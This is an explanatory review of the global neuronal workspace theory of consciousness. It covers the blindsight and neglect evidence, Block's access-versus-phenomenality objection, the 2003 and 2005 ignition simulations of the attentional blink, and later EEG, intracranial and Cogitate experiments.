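There was also evidence for the other two operations. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996), in *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, found that an unseen word affected the response to a second word only if the second followed within about 100 milliseconds. Patients with blindsight point to objects in their blind field only when an experimenter makes them respond.

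### From availability to experience

The argument from these premises to a theory of consciousness has four steps:

1. Long and complex chains of processing can run unconsciously, so activity in the relevant processors is not enough to make something conscious.
2. People can hold, combine and report conscious information in ways that separate processors cannot manage alone, so the brain needs a system that links them. This is the workspace.
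3. Attention helps to decide which stimuli become conscious, so information probably enters the workspace through top-down amplification. Dehaene and Naccache estimated that the amplification must last at least about 100 milliseconds.
4. The resulting global availability "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state".

The experiments support the first step well and make the next two plausible. The fourth is a different kind of claim, which Dehaene and Naccache themselves called a postulate. Their closest evidence came from binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and perception switches between them, though the pictures never change. In monkeys, as many as 90% of cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, respond only to the picture the animal reports seeing. In people, activity in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate areas rises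 when perception switches. This links widespread activity with what people report, but it would also fit a theory in which experience causes global availability, or in which both have a common cause.

On this account, a visual processor can work unconsciously at one moment and contribute to a conscious experience the next, depending on whether the workspace mobilizes it. The processor does not need to send its information to a central place where an inner audience views it.

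### Neglect, scotoma and the blind spot

Dehaene and Naccache proposed two structural conditions that information must meet before it can become conscious. First, neurons must represent it by actively firing. For example, the brain locates sounds partly from the tiny delay between their arrival at the two ears, but it measures this delay through the lengths of its connections, so people hear where a sound comes from without being aware of the delay. Second, the active neurons must have connections to and from the workspace, so that the neurons and the workspace can keep each other active.

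They applied these conditions to three cases in which people fail to see something. Patients with visual neglect, usually after damage to the right parietal lobe, ignore things on their left. Patients with a retinal scotoma have lost part of their visual field because of damage to the retina. Everyone has a blind spot in each eye, where the retina has no light-sensitive cells.

| | Neglect | Retinal scotoma | Normal blind spot |
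|---|---|---|---|
| Person sees the stimulus | No | No | No |
| Person notices the gap in vision | No | Yes | No |
| Brain processes the stimulus unconsciously | Yes | No | No |
| Proposed state of visual processors | Working | No input | No input |
| Proposed state of conscious amplification | Impaired | Working | Absent |

In neglect, the visual processors are active, but the damage disrupts the attention circuits that would amplify their signals. In a scotoma, there is no signal to amplify, but attention still works, so patients can compare the missing input with their memory of seeing and report that they are partly blind. At the blind spot, people have no input and no way to direct attention to its absence. They can discover the blind spot only indirectly, for instance by closing one eye and moving a small object until it disappears.

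This is a neat account of differences doctors already knew about, but it is better supported in some of the three cases than in others. For the blind spot, the main reason to think that attention cannot reach the gap is that nobody notices it, which is what the account is supposed to explain.

The account of neglect led to a firmer prediction that an ignored stimulus should activate the visual areas only briefly, without amplification or correlation with distant areas. Dehaene and Naccache cited a brain-imaging study of one patient, by Geraint Rees and others, as compatible with this. But Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, pointed out that in the same study, unseen faces and houses had activated the same visual pathway with the same timing as seen ones, and the response to unseen faces was just as strong. These results confirm that unseen stimuli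 are processed unconsciously, but not that this processing is weaker or shorter.

### Can an unseen stimulus take control?

The theory also predicts that an unseen stimulus cannot determine which circuit is used. Once a person has consciously prepared for a task, an unseen stimulus can pass through the prepared circuit, as in the number experiment. But if a masked symbol indicated on each trial whether to judge a number's size or its colour, participants should be unable to follow it.

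Later work supports the influence of conscious preparation. The Paris Brain Institute's *unconscious under conscious influence* describes a study in which people processed the meaning of unseen words, but conscious processes strongly influenced how they did so.

The limit itself has held up less well. Dehaene and Naccache said that nobody had explicitly tested it, but a finding that Block described in the same issue came close to doing so. An arrow in the blind field of GY, a patient with blindsight, could guide his attention to a dot there. He even learned the new rule when the researchers changed it so that the arrow misled him about where the dot would appear.

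The neuroscientist Simon van Gaal later obtained more direct evidence. In his 2026 lecture, Dehaene acknowledged van Gaal's findings that unseen stimuli can make people inhibit a response, influence how they switch between tasks, and affect how they adapt to conflicting information. Dehaene replied that these effects are "minuscule" and that a small, brief activation of the prefrontal cortex, or "failed ignition", can explain them.

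This reply is reasonable, but it changes the prediction. The 2001 paper allowed that short stimuli could activate the workspace weakly, but it also held that people could report any stimulus able to alter top-down control. If failed ignition can alter control even slightly, that claim is false as it stands. The weaker claim that unseen stimuli cannot exert strong or lasting control could survive, but testing it would require a stated limit on the size of unconscious effects.

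### Block's objection

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, argued that the theory explains access to information but not experience. He used "phenomenality" for what it is like to have an experience, such as the taste of wine, and "access" for the availability of information for thought, report and action. He distinguished both from reflexive consciousness, in which a person has a thought about the experience. Someone who suddenly notices a jackhammer may realise that it has been going for some time. If they were hearing it all along, they had an experience that the workspace was not broadcasting. Block admitted that their memory of hearing it earlier could be false.

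He also argued that the experimental evidence begs the question. It shows that when people report an experience, they can use the information in many ways, but it cannot rule out experiences they are unable to report. Even if all conscious information is globally available, the particular biology that broadcasts it might be what makes it conscious.

Much of the dispute was about a 1960 experiment by George Sperling. Participants saw a grid of letters for about 50 milliseconds. They said they had seen all or most of the letters, but could name only about half. Yet if a tone immediately afterwards signalled which row to report, they could usually name every letter in it, whichever row it was. Block suggested that they had experienced all the letters but had access to only some.

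Dehaene and Naccache explained the result by dividing information in the brain into three levels. Some is permanently inaccessible (I1), some could enter the workspace if the person attended to it (I2), and a small part is in the workspace now (I3). The letters start in I2, and attention moves a few of them into I3. On this view, the impression of seeing everything comes from how much people could access, not how much they are conscious of at that moment. Block compared the supposed mistake to thinking that a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever one looks.

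Block replied with cases where people could not have looked. In a 1968 experiment by Liss, participants judged letters shown for 40 milliseconds before a mask to be brighter and sharper than letters shown for 9 milliseconds without one. Yet they could name only one in four of the masked letters, compared with three in four of the others, and no tone helped them select letters. People can also see fine lines that are too close together to attend to one at a time. Potential access does not seem to explain the impression of seeing each item in these cases. But the participants might have experienced only something sharp and letter-like, without definite shapes. Block considered this possibility and did not claim strong evidence for experience without reflection.

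In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (2001), the philosopher Daniel Dennett took the opposite side, arguing that global accessibility is consciousness, not its cause. He compared it to fame, which is nothing more than being widely known. This makes the postulate clearer, but it assumes the point that Block disputed.

The three levels answer part of Block's case by coherently explaining Sperling's result, which therefore does not prove that people experience more than they can access. But they do not rule out that people experience the unattended letters, and Dehaene and Naccache only wondered whether the levels might be enough to capture Block's distinction. Researchers who start from reports have trouble distinguishing an experience that nobody can report from no experience at all. Block hoped that several kinds of indirect evidence, each with different flaws, could eventually settle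 the question.

Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, describe the issue as "still intensely debated" and find it unclear how a workspace can account for the subjective character of experience. They also cite evidence that events after a stimulus has disappeared can change whether people consciously perceive it. The tone in Sperling's experiment might therefore bring letters into consciousness rather than select among letters that people already experience. That would favour Dehaene and Naccache's reading of Sperling, but it would not explain the masked letters or the crowded lines.

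## Ignition in the 2003 and 2005 simulations and in later experiments

The theory can explain small unconscious effects as "failed ignition" only if it also explains how ignition succeeds and what can stop it. The Paris group developed that explanation mainly through two computer models, published in 2003 and 2005.

### The idea and the word

In the 1998 model, one group of workspace units suddenly became active and inhibited the rest. Dehaene and Naccache described the same event in 2001 as "auto-catalytic", meaning the activity amplifies itself. They illustrated it with a very small network in which a chain of processors passed activity forward, and one processor also exchanged signals with a distant workspace.

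A short burst of input travelled along the whole chain but caused only weak, brief activity in the workspace. A slightly longer burst gave the processor and the workspace time to start exciting each other, and both stayed active after the input ended.

The network therefore had two thresholds. A stimulus had to last for some minimum time to produce any distinct response, and considerably longer to start the loop. Because the network was noisy, the same short stimulus could produce workspace activity of varying strength. Dehaene and Naccache, who offered the network only as an aid to intuition, compared this with people's reports that they sometimes glimpse a masked stimulus shown for 40 to 50 milliseconds, but that it disappears before they can describe it.

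The group had used the word "ignition" in its 2001 study of masked words. It appears once in the 2003 paper, in quotation marks, among the closing predictions. It became a central term in Dehaene and Changeux's 2005 paper, *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*. They took the term from earlier work on cell assemblies, groups of neurons that excite one another strongly enough to act as a unit, and cited Donald Hebb's 1949 book *The Organization of Behavior* and a 1978 chapter by Valentino Braitenberg.

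### A network of 960 neurons

Dehaene and Changeux published the 2003 model with Claire Sergent, Dehaene's doctoral student. In her 2005 thesis, *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience*, Sergent credits the two men with most of the modelling. The model simulates the attentional blink, in which people looking for two targets in a rapid stream of images often miss the second (T2) if it comes about 100 to 500 milliseconds after the first (T1).

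Unlike the 1998 model, the 2003 model simulated individual neurons, which fire in brief pulses, or spikes. The voltage *V* of each neuron followed this rule:

C dV/dt = −g_leak (V − V_rest) − I

Here C is the neuron's capacity to store charge, and the leak term pulls the voltage back towards its resting value of −67 millivolts. I is the sum of all other currents, including those from other neurons, the stimulus and the vigilance signal. When the voltage reached −48 millivolts, the neuron fired, its voltage dropped to −80 millivolts, and it could not fire again for 4 milliseconds.

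The modellers grouped the neurons into eight columns, each with 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory cells spread over three layers of cortex and a patch of thalamus. Each of the four levels of brain area, A to D, had one column for T1 and one for T2. The T1 and T2 columns could be active at the same time in the perceptual areas, A and B, but competed in the higher areas, C and D.

Fast connections carried signals from each area up to the next, and slower ones ran from each area down to every area below it. The effect of the descending connections depended on the receiving neuron's voltage. Their channels opened to about 5% of their maximum in a neuron at rest, but to about 14% in one that other inputs had already raised to −50 millivolts. Top-down signals therefore mainly amplified neurons already responding, much as they had multiplied other inputs in the 1998 model.

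### Simulating the attentional blink

The modellers stimulated the T1 neurons for 40 milliseconds. A wave of activity rose through the four areas, and about 80 milliseconds later, signals from the higher areas produced sustained firing in the T1 neurons. Meanwhile, inhibition suppressed the T2 neurons in areas C and D.

If T2 arrived 150 milliseconds after T1, it activated areas A and B normally but did not spread further. If it arrived after 250 milliseconds, the T1 activity had faded and T2 could spread through all four areas. This pattern resembles recordings from people, in which early electrical responses to a missed target persist during the attentional blink but the P3 wave drops sharply. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux proposed that the P3 reflects the sudden activation of workspace neurons.

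The timing fits less well. The simulated network had recovered by 250 milliseconds, roughly when people in the group's own experiment were missing T2 most often. The modellers acknowledged such differences and attributed them partly to the model's signal delays, which they had estimated from the visual areas of monkeys. The attentional blink also disappears when people ignore T1, but the network included no mechanism for ignoring it.

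When the modellers removed the descending connections, halved their strength or limited them to neighbouring areas, the blink disappeared. Presumably, T1's activity no longer lasted long enough in the workspace to block T2. This result raises a question about how the model represents conscious access, because the modellers treated firing in C or D as a sign that a person could report T2. By that measure, T2 became reportable even without descending connections, although access requires top-down amplification according to the theory.

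### Do people see all or nothing?

Across simulated trials with the same delay, T2 produced either strong or weak firing in area D, with little in between. If the brain works the same way, people should see a target fully on some trials and not at all on others. Averaging these trials together would make visibility appear to decline gradually.

In a test of this, ten French students watched a stream of letter strings, each shown for 43 milliseconds and followed by a blank of the same length. The first target (T1) was XOOX or OXXO, and the second (T2) was a number word. After each trial, the students rated how well they had seen T2 by moving a cursor between "not seen" and "maximal visibility", then reported the middle letters of T1.

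Average visibility was 80% when T2 came eight items after T1, but 51.5% when it came three items after. With the three-item gap, 21.7% of ratings were at the very bottom of the scale and 21.4% at the very top. More than half were in between, although the 2003 paper states that participants almost never used intermediate positions. But even when T2 was easy to see, only about 49% of ratings were at the very top. A mixture of the ratings for easily visible and absent words accounted for more than 91% of the variation during the blink.

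Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux presented the experiment as a test of the model's prediction, but in her thesis Sergent introduced the model as a possible mechanism for a pattern the group had already observed. The difference may only reflect how she organised the thesis, but it is a reason not to treat the result as a fully independent test.

The results of a control experiment fit the theory less well. Ten other participants saw a single masked word for between 14 and 86 milliseconds, and their ratings rose gradually with duration, whereas the 2001 network had suggested a sharp threshold. Sergent and Dehaene proposed that longer exposure lets more detail into consciousness, since people reported seeing a few features, then letters, then the whole word. However, the ratings also seemed to jump between 29 and 43 milliseconds, and Sergent's thesis mentions a later masking study that found a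 discontinuity.

A third experiment varied the delay and duration of T2. When T2 appeared for 57 milliseconds during the blink, ratings clustered at zero and around 65%. This suggests that access can be all-or-none even though the amount of detail varies. A slide in Dehaene's *What is consciousness, and what are its neuronal mechanisms?* (2026) shows a similar division between "linear accumulation" and the "all-or-none ignition" that follows it.

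### The 2005 model

The 2005 model used the same columns and four levels to study how the network's own activity affects incoming stimuli. Ignition happened in five steps:

1. A stimulus excited the lowest area, and a brief wave of activity rose from A towards D.
2. If the stimulus was strong and long enough, the higher areas sent signals back down that amplified the activity below.
3. Rising and descending signals kept each other going across all four areas for 200 to 300 milliseconds.
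4. The active neurons inhibited those that represented the rival stimulus.
5. Each spike made an excitatory neuron slightly harder to activate, until this fatigue ended the loop.

The rising wave and the descending amplification produced two separate peaks of firing in the lowest area. When Dehaene and Changeux disabled the descending connections, only the early peak remained, and activity ended when the stimulus did. When they weakened the connections instead, a stimulus had to last longer to cause ignition.

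They treated the duration of 200 to 300 milliseconds as only a rough indication, because it depended on the settings they chose. With fatigue switched off, activity continued indefinitely. They did consider it a general result that a brief stimulus could start a state whose duration did not depend on how long the stimulus lasted.

The lower the network's vigilance, the longer a stimulus had to last to cause ignition. At a high level of vigilance, 5 milliseconds could be enough. At a lower level it took 15 milliseconds, and at a lower level still, more than 30. Below that, even a long and intense stimulus failed to cause ignition. In the range where ignition took more than 30 milliseconds, the network was silent until stimulated. Dehaene and Changeux tentatively compared this state with the minimally conscious state, in which patients with severe brain damage show intermittent signs of perception.

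Near the threshold, identical stimuli sometimes caused ignition and sometimes did not. Dehaene and Changeux ran 100 trials with the same 15-millisecond stimulus at the same level of vigilance. The early peak appeared on most trials, but the later one was either absent or strong and prolonged. The average responses with and without ignition were almost the same until they separated sharply about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus.

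Nothing in this version of the model was random, so the state of the neurons before the stimulus fully determined each outcome. Ignition was more likely if the stimulus arrived when an ongoing oscillation had brought neurons in the lowest area closer to firing. This was the only broad measure of prior activity that predicted the outcome, and the evidence for it was modest (*p* < 0.045).

As vigilance rose past a critical level, fast oscillations appeared, and their size grew smoothly from zero in proportion to the square root of the distance from that level. Ignition, by contrast, made firing, oscillations and coordination between areas all jump at once. On this account, people can be more or less awake, but a particular stimulus either gains access to consciousness or does not.

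### Trains of thought and missed stimuli

At high vigilance, the network could also ignite without any stimulus. This activity usually began in area D and spread downwards. At still higher vigilance, one such episode followed another, a sequence that Dehaene and Changeux compared to William James's "stream" of consciousness.

To see how these spontaneous episodes affected perception, they reran a simulation in which one had occurred, adding a rival stimulus at different times. The stimulus caused only a brief rising wave of activity when it came during the episode. It triggered ignition normally when it came before or after, and if it came just before, the episode did not occur.

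They suggested that this competition could explain inattentional blindness, which experiments usually study by keeping people busy with a set task. It also implies that someone absorbed in unrelated thoughts should sometimes miss a clearly visible stimulus. In those cases, activity in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate areas should already be high before the stimulus appears.

### From ignition to broadcasting

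Ignition is supposed to broadcast the same content through the long axons of the active neurons to processors for speech, memory, evaluation and movement. The sustained activity gives these processors time to use the content, and the inhibition of rival groups keeps them from receiving more than one content at a time.

The 2005 model simulated only the beginning of this process. Its four areas contained no processors for speech or memory, and nothing outside the loop used the information. Dehaene and Changeux said that in a more complete model, ignition would spread beyond areas C and D. They showed how a stimulus could take over a small network and keep it active, but they assumed that the rest of the brain would then receive the content. In Klatzmann and colleagues' model of the macaque cortex, activity spreads through a much larger network, but this does not show that many processors are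 using the same information.

The simulations also leave open how far activity must spread to produce experience. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme had proposed that feedback within visual areas might be enough for a form of experience that people cannot report, whereas Dehaene and Changeux required a single state linking many distant areas. Because they took ignition across all four levels to be the mechanism of access, their model cannot test whether a smaller loop would be enough for experience.

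### Early recordings

The models predicted that seen and unseen stimuli should produce similar early activity and then diverge. Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene tested this in 2005 by recording electrical activity from the scalp during the attentional blink. Unseen words produced normal early responses, but these diverged from the responses to seen words at about 270 milliseconds. After that, only seen words produced several further responses. The order of events matched the model, though the divergence came much later than the 110 milliseconds in the 2005 simulation.

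Electrodes inside the brain gave more precise recordings. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) used them to compare responses to masked and unmasked words in ten patients. Masked words activated many cortical areas, mostly within the first 300 milliseconds, but without coherent activity over long distances. Unmasked words produced longer-lasting voltage changes, especially in the prefrontal cortex, as well as stronger fast oscillations and more communication between distant areas.

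These findings support the idea of a brief wave followed by a lasting, widespread state. However, the long-distance coordination was in the beta range, roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second, whereas the 2003 paper had predicted it in the faster gamma range. As in the group's earlier study of masked words, the masks also changed the stimulus itself, which weakens the comparison.

### Ignition without a report

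In most of these experiments, people had to report what they saw, so some of the late activity could come from deciding on an answer, remembering it or preparing to give it. This objection applies especially to the P3. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report*, published in 2026, still lists the P3 as a proposed marker of conscious access, alongside an earlier signal, at about 200 milliseconds over the back of the head, that other researchers associate with experience itself.

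In *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (2022), the early signal at the back of the head and brief changes in widespread cortical and subcortical networks occurred whether or not people reported what they saw. The P3 and other late, persistent signals depended on the report. This is strong evidence against using the P3 as a general sign of ignition. The results also challenge the theory more directly, because the activity that remained without a report was widespread but brief.

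Sergent and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report* (2021). They played sounds to people and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Even when participants had no task, their brain responses to the same sound diverged at about 250 to 300 milliseconds, with activity continuing on some trials but not on others. When the researchers interrupted task-free listening at random moments to ask what participants had heard, the late activity predicted their answers.

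This supports the 2003 model's central claim, that identical stimuli can have two distinct outcomes, without requiring listeners to respond to every sound. But some of the frontal activity that accompanied explicit reports was absent during task-free listening. Part of the activity that earlier studies had attributed to conscious access may therefore reflect the task instead.

### The Cogitate experiment

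In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a larger test in *Nature*, titled *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of the two theories agreed on their predictions beforehand, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments. Integrated information theory locates the basis of consciousness mainly in the back of the cortex.

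The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They looked for particular targets, so many of the images were clearly visible but irrelevant to the task. The researchers measured brain activity with fMRI, magnetic recordings from outside the head, or electrodes inside it.

The workspace theory predicts that the prefrontal cortex will ignite when an image appears and again when it disappears, because the content of consciousness changes both times. The consortium found that activity in part of the frontal cortex carried information about the kind of image, and that frontal and early visual areas synchronised in a way that depended on what people saw. Both results favour the workspace theory. But the prefrontal cortex generally did not ignite when the image disappeared, and it carried little information about some features that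 people could see, such as the direction a face was turned. Integrated information theory also failed an important test, because the sustained synchronisation it predicted within the back of the cortex did not appear.

Supporters of the workspace theory can reply that participants had no reason to attend to the disappearance of an image or the direction of a face, and so may not have been conscious of them at each moment. All the images were also easy to see, so the experiment did not compare conscious with unconscious perception. These are reasonable limits on what the results can show. But supporters had accepted the prediction about disappearing images before the data came in, knowing what the task would be. If they explain the failed prediction by saying that people did not notice the change, they need independent evidence of what people noticed.

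The absence of a second ignition when the stimulus disappeared is less of a problem for the 2005 simulation than for the later prediction that one would occur. The simulated network had no neurons to represent a stimulus disappearing. When a stimulus lasted longer than about 230 milliseconds, activity in the network's lowest area continued for about as long as the stimulus. The prediction came from a broader idea about how the workspace updates its contents, which the founding models had not simulated.

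In a March lecture, Dehaene (2026) still used the ratings from the blink experiment to illustrate the "all-or-nothing nature of conscious perception". He also cited a 2008 study that found target selection to be "suppressed, delayed, and diffused" during the blink. All-or-nothing ignition alone explains the suppression but not the delay or diffusion. To explain those, the model would also have to let T1 delay the ignition of T2 by varying amounts, which could make people confuse T2 with later items.
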